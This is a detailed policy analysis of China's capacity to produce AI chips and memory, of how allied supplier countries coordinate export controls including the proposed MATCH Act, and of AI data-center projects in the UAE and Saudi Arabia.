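Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC prints its best chips with older immersion DUV machines. Chipmakers name each generation of technology in nanometers, and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors. An immersion machine can print a 28-nanometer pattern in one exposure. To reach 7 nanometers, a factory has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error.

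China has begun to make immersion machines itself. The Information reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai was mass-producing them and that SMIC, CXMT and a third chipmaker would get the first ones that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this more modestly as a move toward limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output so far at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

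A month before the news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would make these machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because five machines a year is not a commercial scale, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* presents the news as an embarrassment for it.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that the engineers salvage parts from older machines, buy others through middlemen, and have trouble copying the mirrors that only Zeiss can make. By August 2026, the prototype had not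 made any chips.

In October, a Chinese startup called Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype of an EUV light source, one component of such a machine, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype performs far below what a factory needs. The experts Jo cites doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Even if the experts are right, China could still have a working chip in 2030, because a laboratory can print a few chips long before it has a machine that a factory can run every day.

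### Yield and density at SMIC

Defects ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and the share that works is called the yield. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield at 7 nanometers below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Bigger chips have lower yields because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's chips, if 70 percent of a factory's small phone processors work, only about 12 percent of chips close to the maximum size would work at the same defect rate.

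This is probably why Huawei made its newest AI chip smaller. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the previous chip, the 910C. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. But it also made the chip weaker, with fewer operations a second than the 910C and about half as many as an H100. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

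SMIC's best process in mass production also fits fewer transistors into the same area, about 113 million per square millimeter, which is half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and TSMC's processes to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### Memory

A shortage of HBM currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's production capacity does. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the few months before the controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so Huawei's share was enough for about a million chips after losses in packaging. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on whatever HBM Chinese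 companies can make and smugglers can bring in.

CXMT is the main Chinese supplier. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type that still earns the established makers most of their HBM revenue, by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). An earlier report, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, said CXMT was already producing small quantities. Reuters' sources put the yield at only 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and one said the chips performed more like the previous generation. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get 2 to 3.5 times as many usable chips from the same wafers.

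CXMT is going ahead anyway, which shows how severe the shortage is. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three of its domestic competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent.

Huawei has designed one version of the 950, the 950PR, around slower memory. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and an apparent photograph of it that the memory is not HBM. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) and list its memory as HBM. If they are right, China may be producing more HBM than Epoch AI thinks. But their label may come from Huawei's diagnostic software, which also calls the memory HBM, and the memory is half as fast as the older 910C's, which fits Epoch AI's reading better. Shan and Patel also found signs of production trouble. Only a fraction of the processor dies and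 memory stacks meet their targets, so Huawei sells many versions of the chip and pairs its weaker processors with its weaker memory.

### Packaging and software

China is stronger in packaging. Its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover many of the tools they need for more advanced packaging. Huawei hopes to use this strength to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei is using it in a phone chip first and plans to bring it to the Ascend line in 2030.

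A stacked chip works only if both of its layers work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from the largest dies would. Heat is also a problem, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps ten. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips, with denser layers, in 2028.

Software affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. Huawei's software, CANN, is more than a decade younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers have complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve quickly, though, because Chinese developers are short of chips and have good reason to help Huawei find and fix the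 software's problems.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, based on how many each source of memory could support. Half are 950PRs, which use the slower memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025. The rest are 950DTs, a version of the 950 with faster memory. Of these, 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans.

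These chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That gives Huawei a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's computing power is no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI then estimates what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory by counting only chips with Chinese HBM. It starts with estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that the wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM will rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth as much from a smaller company, XMC, subtracts losses and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete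 for it. On these assumptions, Huawei produces about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia produces nearly 100 million. Huawei's share stays around 1 percent or below throughout.

This figure somewhat underestimates what China can make alone, because it leaves out the 950PR. If CXMT supplies that chip's memory, as Epoch AI thinks it could, Huawei's 2026 output without foreign memory would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, just over 2 percent of Nvidia's. But Huawei's published plans do not include more chips of this kind.

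Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. By that measure, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth matters a lot for running a model because the chip has to read the parameters repeatedly as it generates an answer.

More memory will help Huawei less over time. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028, its advantage in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to nine times, so the total is still about 100 times. Weak processors then hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory does. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese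 suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's production of wafers for HBM grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher because it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

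McGuire had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier forecast based on the two companies' product plans and reports of Huawei's production. He expected Huawei's output to fall to between 1 and 2 percent of Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 800,000 Ascend chips, matches McGuire's most aggressive case. Huawei therefore seems to have made more chips than he thought likely, but each is so weak that the extra chips made little difference to the ratio.

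### Linked systems and live traffic

Huawei may be able to make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack through its fastest network. Huawei already sells a 384-chip system and planned to ship one with 8,192 chips, called a SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. But distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections that can get congested, whereas any chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

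SuperPoDs also need a lot of chips. McGuire calculates that even on his most aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. That would do little to match American capacity, but each one has roughly the computing power of 4,100 H100s. If SuperPoDs ran as efficiently as H100 clusters, two could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and about twenty could perform 10²⁷.

The best new evidence for Huawei's chips concerns running models. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median request began returning output in 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Requests were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens.

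The system had less work to do than that length suggests. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that 97.2 percent of the input was already in a cache of results from earlier requests, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request. The figures also come from the 950DT, the version that needs scarce HBM.

Still, a leading developer now relies on these chips to serve its customers. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. Before DeepSeek's latest releases, Epoch AI judged CANN to be years behind CUDA. The newer evidence supports Shan and Patel's view on running models. It is weaker evidence about training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and where DeepSeek's earlier attempt failed.

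### How much Chinese production matters

How much 1 percent of Nvidia's output matters depends on whether a restriction has to keep China behind or stop it from crossing a fixed threshold. The table shows how long one year's production of Ascend chips would take to complete a training run, assuming that the chips all work on it together and match the efficiency of H100s running at 40 percent of top speed.

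| Huawei's production | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP | Time to 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory | 880,000 | Under 4% | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% | 8 months | Over 6 years | Over 60 years |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
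| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of 2028 output | About 2 days | 2 to 3 weeks | 5 to 8 months |

Cutting off China's foreign supply therefore cannot enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP even now. The 240,000 chips that Huawei can make this year with Chinese HBM could complete a run of that size in about eight months, or about 16 if poor software halved their efficiency. A limit of 10²⁸ would probably fail by 2028, and one of 10²⁹ could last until about 2030. These dates assume that China starts with no chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that it has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, not counting Huawei's production in 2026.

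Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make that year could perform 10²⁸ operations a year at full speed. They doubted that the chips were enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers share them and many of them run existing models. That fairly describes an ordinary market, but a government determined to cross the line could take chips away from other uses.

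The prospects for keeping China behind are much better. If Epoch AI is right, Nvidia alone will produce about a hundred times as much computing power in 2028 as Huawei makes with Chinese HBM. China would also have few chips to spare for other countries outside an agreement, although Huawei's cloud business has begun to offer Ascend 950 computing abroad. But if the coalition's members stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 alone would be enough for China to pass them.

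### Did the controls speed this up?

Others share Chan's view that export controls have pushed China to do all this sooner. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) traces the drive for Chinese chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist and Chinese companies realized they could lose a supplier overnight. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) calls the controls a catalyst for the EUV project.

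The argument is most convincing for software. DeepSeek's engineers would have had much less reason to write code for Ascend chips if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, and that code makes Huawei's chips more useful to everyone else in China. The argument probably holds for EUV too, since a chipmaker that could order machines from ASML would have little reason to spend money salvaging old parts. It is less clear for memory. CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the United States did not restrict HBM until that December, though earlier controls on chips may have given CXMT a reason to start.

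But Chan also found that the controls limit what China can produce, and Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to them. McGuire agrees, and estimates that if the United States relaxed its controls, three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make annually until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026. Even if the controls brought Chinese self-sufficiency forward by several years, China probably has far less computing power today than it would have had without them.

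If China became able to make its own chips sooner, that would matter more to a halt that has to last for decades than to a shorter one. If a Chinese EUV machine arrived five years early, outsiders would sooner lose whatever control they have over China's chip supply.

The stockpile of foreign memory also suggests that the timing of controls matters. Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and Huawei built AI chips with them for the next two years.

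## Whether supplier countries keep their controls in step

Chinese companies had time to stockpile foreign memory chips before the American control took effect. Such delays are common. The United States has usually acted first and then spent months or years persuading the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to follow. It has also changed its policy more often than they have. The case for an allied coalition, however, assumes that all five will deny China the same goods at the same time.

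### The record since 2019

| Date | Government | Control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | United States | Puts Huawei on a trade blacklist |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Lets ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
| 2020 | United States | Extends its Huawei rules to chips made abroad with American tools; TSMC stops supplying Huawei that September |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
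| June 2023 | Netherlands | Issues a license requirement for ASML's most precise immersion machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Begins to require licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Tightens its chip limits and claims authority over some less precise immersion machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea |
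| April to August 2025 | United States | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them again |
| June 2025 | Taiwan | Requires exporters to get a license before selling to Huawei or SMIC |
| January 2026 | United States | Opens the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies |

Japan and the Netherlands acted eight or nine months after the American controls of October 2022. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes such delays to a coordination problem, in which restrictions work only if all suppliers adopt them, but no government wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

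The allies have maintained their controls on EUV machines, the most important ones. ASML has never shipped one to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The allies have mostly disagreed about older machines, which bring in a lot of money.

### What each supplier controls and what it earns in China

Dutch law requires a license for some of ASML's immersion DUV machines, and the company still sells others to China. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, while demand from AI has raised its total sales to record levels. If the Netherlands agreed to tighter controls now, ASML would therefore lose a smaller share of its business than it would have a year ago, but IO+'s *ASML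 caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

Japan requires a license to sell 23 kinds of equipment to any country outside a group of about 40 friendly ones, a rule that covers China without naming it. Its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, depended on China even more than ASML did, earning around two-fifths of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. Japan's Nikon is the only established maker of immersion machines besides ASML, so if the Netherlands stopped selling them and Japan did not, Chinese factories could turn to Nikon, although it makes far fewer.

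South Korea has mostly followed American rules instead of writing its own. American law stops SK Hynix and Samsung from selling HBM to China, and it applies to them because they make the memory with American technology. Both companies also depend heavily on factories in China. Samsung makes roughly 40 percent of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary working memory in Wuxi. These factories need American tools. In August 2025, Washington announced that it would withdraw the standing permission to send tools there, and it later replaced that permission with one-year approvals. The United States could withhold these approvals to punish South Korea if it stops cooperating, and China could threaten the factories if it continues.

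Taiwan has the least money at stake. TSMC earned about a tenth of its 2025 revenue from customers in China and three-quarters from North America. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its control list nearly five years after American rules had ended TSMC's sales to Huawei, so the listing changed little for Huawei, formerly TSMC's largest Chinese customer. But it gave Taiwanese prosecutors a domestic law to enforce against smaller suppliers.

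The allies' controls overlap but differ. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide for themselves which machines to license, while many of the restrictions on South Korean and Taiwanese companies come from American law. The US government could therefore lift those restrictions on South Korea's memory makers without any decision by the South Korean government.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would set allies a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the bill's two main parts: a ban on selling certain machines to anyone in China, even a factory that makes only simple chips, and restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies.

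The countrywide ban covers chokepoint equipment that China cannot make for itself, with immersion DUV machines as the main example. China's limited production of these machines could complicate that test. The five companies are CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The sponsors want to cut off the companies' facilities from all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. Including CXMT could slow China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

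The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies a chance to act first. It directs American officials to begin talks with supplier countries at once. Allies could use different controls if these had "the same practical effect." If an ally had not made enough progress after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods and which Washington held in reserve during its earlier talks with the Dutch. A national security waiver could extend the negotiations.

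The rule would reach ASML and Tokyo Electron because their machines rely on some American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that if the companies kept servicing restricted machines, the United States could in theory cut them off from that technology, fine them or seize their assets. Fines are more plausible than a cutoff, which is hard to believe. Without American parts, ASML could not build the EUV machines that TSMC needs to make chips for Nvidia, and American AI companies would be among the first to suffer.

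A 150-day deadline would also give Chinese factories another chance to stockpile. ASML builds about 53 immersion machines in that time, based on James's figure of 130 a year. Other customers want them too, and Dutch licensing already limits which models China can buy, but Chinese buyers managed to stockpile a lot of HBM in the last few months before the HBM control took effect.

The ban on servicing could work faster than the ban on sales, because it would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make with the immersion machines they already own.

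Lawmakers have since softened the bill. An early amendment dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes into very cold wafers, mainly for flash memory. In later negotiations, lawmakers replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement to get American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This change makes the bill easier for the allies to accept, but how strict it is would depend on the administration that issues the permits.

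#### The Dutch objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against the bill. He said that the Netherlands shared American concerns about sensitive technology reaching military users, but that "cooperation by force" was undesirable (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It was Dutch ministers' second trip there over the bill in a short period, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes him as mainly irritated after the talks. On the same trip, he signed the Netherlands up to the American-led Pax Silica, for which Taiwan had also expressed support.

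Dutch objections grew sharper as the bill advanced. In November, the foreign ministry called American rules that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners," and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to." On December 2, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extraordinarily unwise while appearing with French President Emmanuel Macron, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). Two days later, Jetten said that the cabinet would write to Congress, as the Dutch parliament had (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

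These objections are partly about money and partly about who decides. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, adds that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but China's work on immersion and EUV machines gives the argument some support.

None of this means the Netherlands is leaving the coalition. The Dutch government is already preparing for the bill to pass. It could adopt matching rules within the 150 days, as it did in 2024, so that Dutch officials would at least issue the licenses themselves. But if it complied under protest, it might be less willing to help with the next request, such as a limit on AI training.

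#### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by December 4, 2026, but was close to doing so. Republicans wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips sent abroad.

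All three measures gained support in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

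According to Dutch reporting, the vote will be in mid-December, and the MATCH Act is almost certain to pass if it remains part of the defense bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, is less certain. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Darrell West of Brookings thinks Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the defense spending and money for the war in Iran.

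Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. In July, however, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on this one because of its cost and the Iran war, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). If Trump signed the measures before the end of December, the allies' 150 days would run out by the end of May 2027.

### A breach without a change of policy

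A supplier country can keep its controls in place and still supply China by accident. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because TSMC had made a matching chip for it. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

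RAND says Huawei got roughly three million dies this way. Those dies had more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If Huawei had turned every die into a working chip, the chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in about a month.

Huawei also needed memory to use the dies. Three million dies are enough for 1.5 million of its 910C chips, which have two each, but its stockpile of foreign HBM would support only about a million of the chips. SemiAnalysis traces most of China's stockpile to Samsung. Samsung's sales were legal at the time, whereas TSMC's dies should never have reached Huawei. Huawei still sold an AI chip with a Taiwanese-made processor and South Korean memory while both governments were cooperating with Washington.

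The United States responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes chip factories treat an advanced processor as a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. The rule addresses the weakness the order exposed, since TSMC had relied on a customer's account of what the chip was for. It also puts more of the enforcement work on private companies, which lose business whenever they turn a customer away.

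American companies have had lapses too. The Commerce Department has fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries over sales to China, according to Manufacturing Dive. Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. That week, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits. The Chip Security Act would make such tracking a legal requirement.

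### The American sales of H200 chips

The United States asks its allies to give up sales in China but has not settled what its own companies may sell there. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025, it took a share of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department issued the rules a month later.

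If the approved Chinese companies had ordered all the chips they were allowed, about 750,000, they would have added nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. The Dutch could fairly ask why ASML should stop servicing old machines to limit Huawei's production when Washington was willing to let China buy almost as much computing power from the United States.

Probably far fewer H200s reached China than the limit allowed, though the number is uncertain. Bessent says China ordered few. Nvidia has since stopped selling them under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Even if all of that revenue had come from H200s, at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold only 80,000, about a tenth of the approved total. However, 80,000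 H200s could still perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year.

China's reluctance to buy therefore limited the sales more than American law did. The AI Overwatch Act would make the law stricter by giving Congress 30 days to block licenses for chips below the Blackwell level. But its ban on Blackwell-class chips could end after 18 months, a term negotiators had already shortened from two years. An ally deciding whether to give up part of its Chinese market permanently would have reason to ask which chips the United States will sell to China in 2028.

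### Chinese pressure through minerals

China can also discourage cooperation by restricting its own exports. In August 2023, it began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium, another metal used in chips, shortly after the Japanese and Dutch governments announced their controls on machines. Its 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States also covered germanium and came the day after Washington restricted HBM.

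China's strongest move came in October 2025, with new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and lasers, including those in chipmaking machines. It claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over machines that contain American technology. It also planned to review sales for use in advanced chips case by case.

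China's pressure worked, at least for a time. Ten days before China announced its rules, the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. After Trump met Xi at the end of October, each government suspended its new measure, initially for a year. China won a delay in the new US restriction, but Washington kept its older controls on chips and machines.

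China has pressured the allies separately. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers began to run short of basic chips within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November 2025. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they might serve military purposes. China has also denounced the three American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

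China would still have more to lose from a full break. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. This helps explain why Beijing has used its controls to bargain and been willing to suspend them. The comparison is less useful for judging what the allies would do, however. A shortage of car parts was enough to change Dutch policy on Nexperia, although the Netherlands had far less at stake in that company than in ASML.

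### Which departure would break the coalition

If one supplier country began to sell freely to China while continuing to sell to everyone else, how much China gained would depend on what it still lacked.

If only Japan left, the coalition would probably survive. China could buy more etching and coating tools and some of Nikon's immersion machines, which would help SMIC and CXMT expand. But China would still have no EUV machines, because neither Nikon nor Tokyo Electron makes them.

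The Netherlands could leave in two ways. If it only refused to adopt the MATCH Act, China would keep roughly the access to immersion machines and servicing that it has now. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. That forecast already assumes that Chinese memory production will grow quickly, so continued Dutch sales would not overturn it. If the Netherlands sold EUV machines, it would remove the main limit on how good Chinese chips can become. But Chinese factories would need several years to install the machines and learn to use them, and the United States could stop ASML's production by withholding the light source from San Diego. An EUV sale would therefore break the coalition if it had to last for decades rather than three years.

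South Korea and Taiwan could change the balance much sooner. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will produce a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. That lead comes about equally from having more memory and from getting more computing power out of each gigabyte. South Korean memory could close most of the memory gap, and Taiwanese processors could close much of the efficiency gap, though some of that gap comes from Nvidia's better designs. If only one of the two countries dropped its controls, Nvidia would still produce roughly ten times as much computing power as Huawei, but if both did, most of its advantage would disappear.

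Either departure would therefore badly damage an effort to keep China far behind, without ending it at once. Neither looks likely, because both countries rely on American protection, TSMC earns most of its money from American customers, and American law would still forbid the memory sales unless Washington allowed them. The coalition could also lose Taiwan to a Chinese attack, which would cut off its own supply of chips.

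The United States is the only member whose departure would break the coalition immediately. McGuire's estimate implies that H200 sales to China could by themselves exceed China's own chip production for the next couple of years. Once Nvidia was serving Chinese customers, the allies would have little reason to keep turning them away. The control on South Korean memory is an American rule, so a president who wanted a trade deal could lift it without asking any ally.

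## Gulf states as hosts of AI data centers

American export controls also affect which countries can host large AI data centers. Since 2025, the US government has made it possible to build very large ones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have money and energy but make no AI chips. An AI restriction would need these states' cooperation if their governments could use the chips on their territory to break it. Whether they could depends on how many chips are there and who controls them.

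### From agreements to working chips

The researcher Lennart Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States extended its chip controls to both countries in 2023. The largest projects there therefore began with talks between governments. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

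Saudi Arabia's plans center on Humain, a state-backed company. In November 2025, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and develop sites with xAI, including a 500 MW site, Business Recorder reported. It now plans more than 6 GW of capacity.

The first licenses covered only a small part of this. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Humain and G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips, so each license was enough for about 70 MW.

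In July 2026, the department went much further for the UAE with a rule that lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies listed in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) are the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other Emirati buyers still need licenses, as does Humain.

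Deliveries are harder to trace, because companies tend to announce a site's power rather than the arrival of its chips. Some AMD chips have reached Saudi Arabia and were serving customers there by September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). In October, Humain announced up to 84 MW more, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips, with the first due by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). That is less than 5 percent of the 600,000 it had said it would buy.

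The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was still "expected" in late October. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, listed no chips in operation but projected that two buildings with 253,000 H100-equivalents would open in December. The projection is uncertain because its latest satellite image was a year old, and a similar data center elsewhere in the UAE has been delayed by more than a year. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt, with about two million H100-equivalents, in January 2028.

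| Stage | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed or announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | More than 6 GW; 600,000 Nvidia chips |
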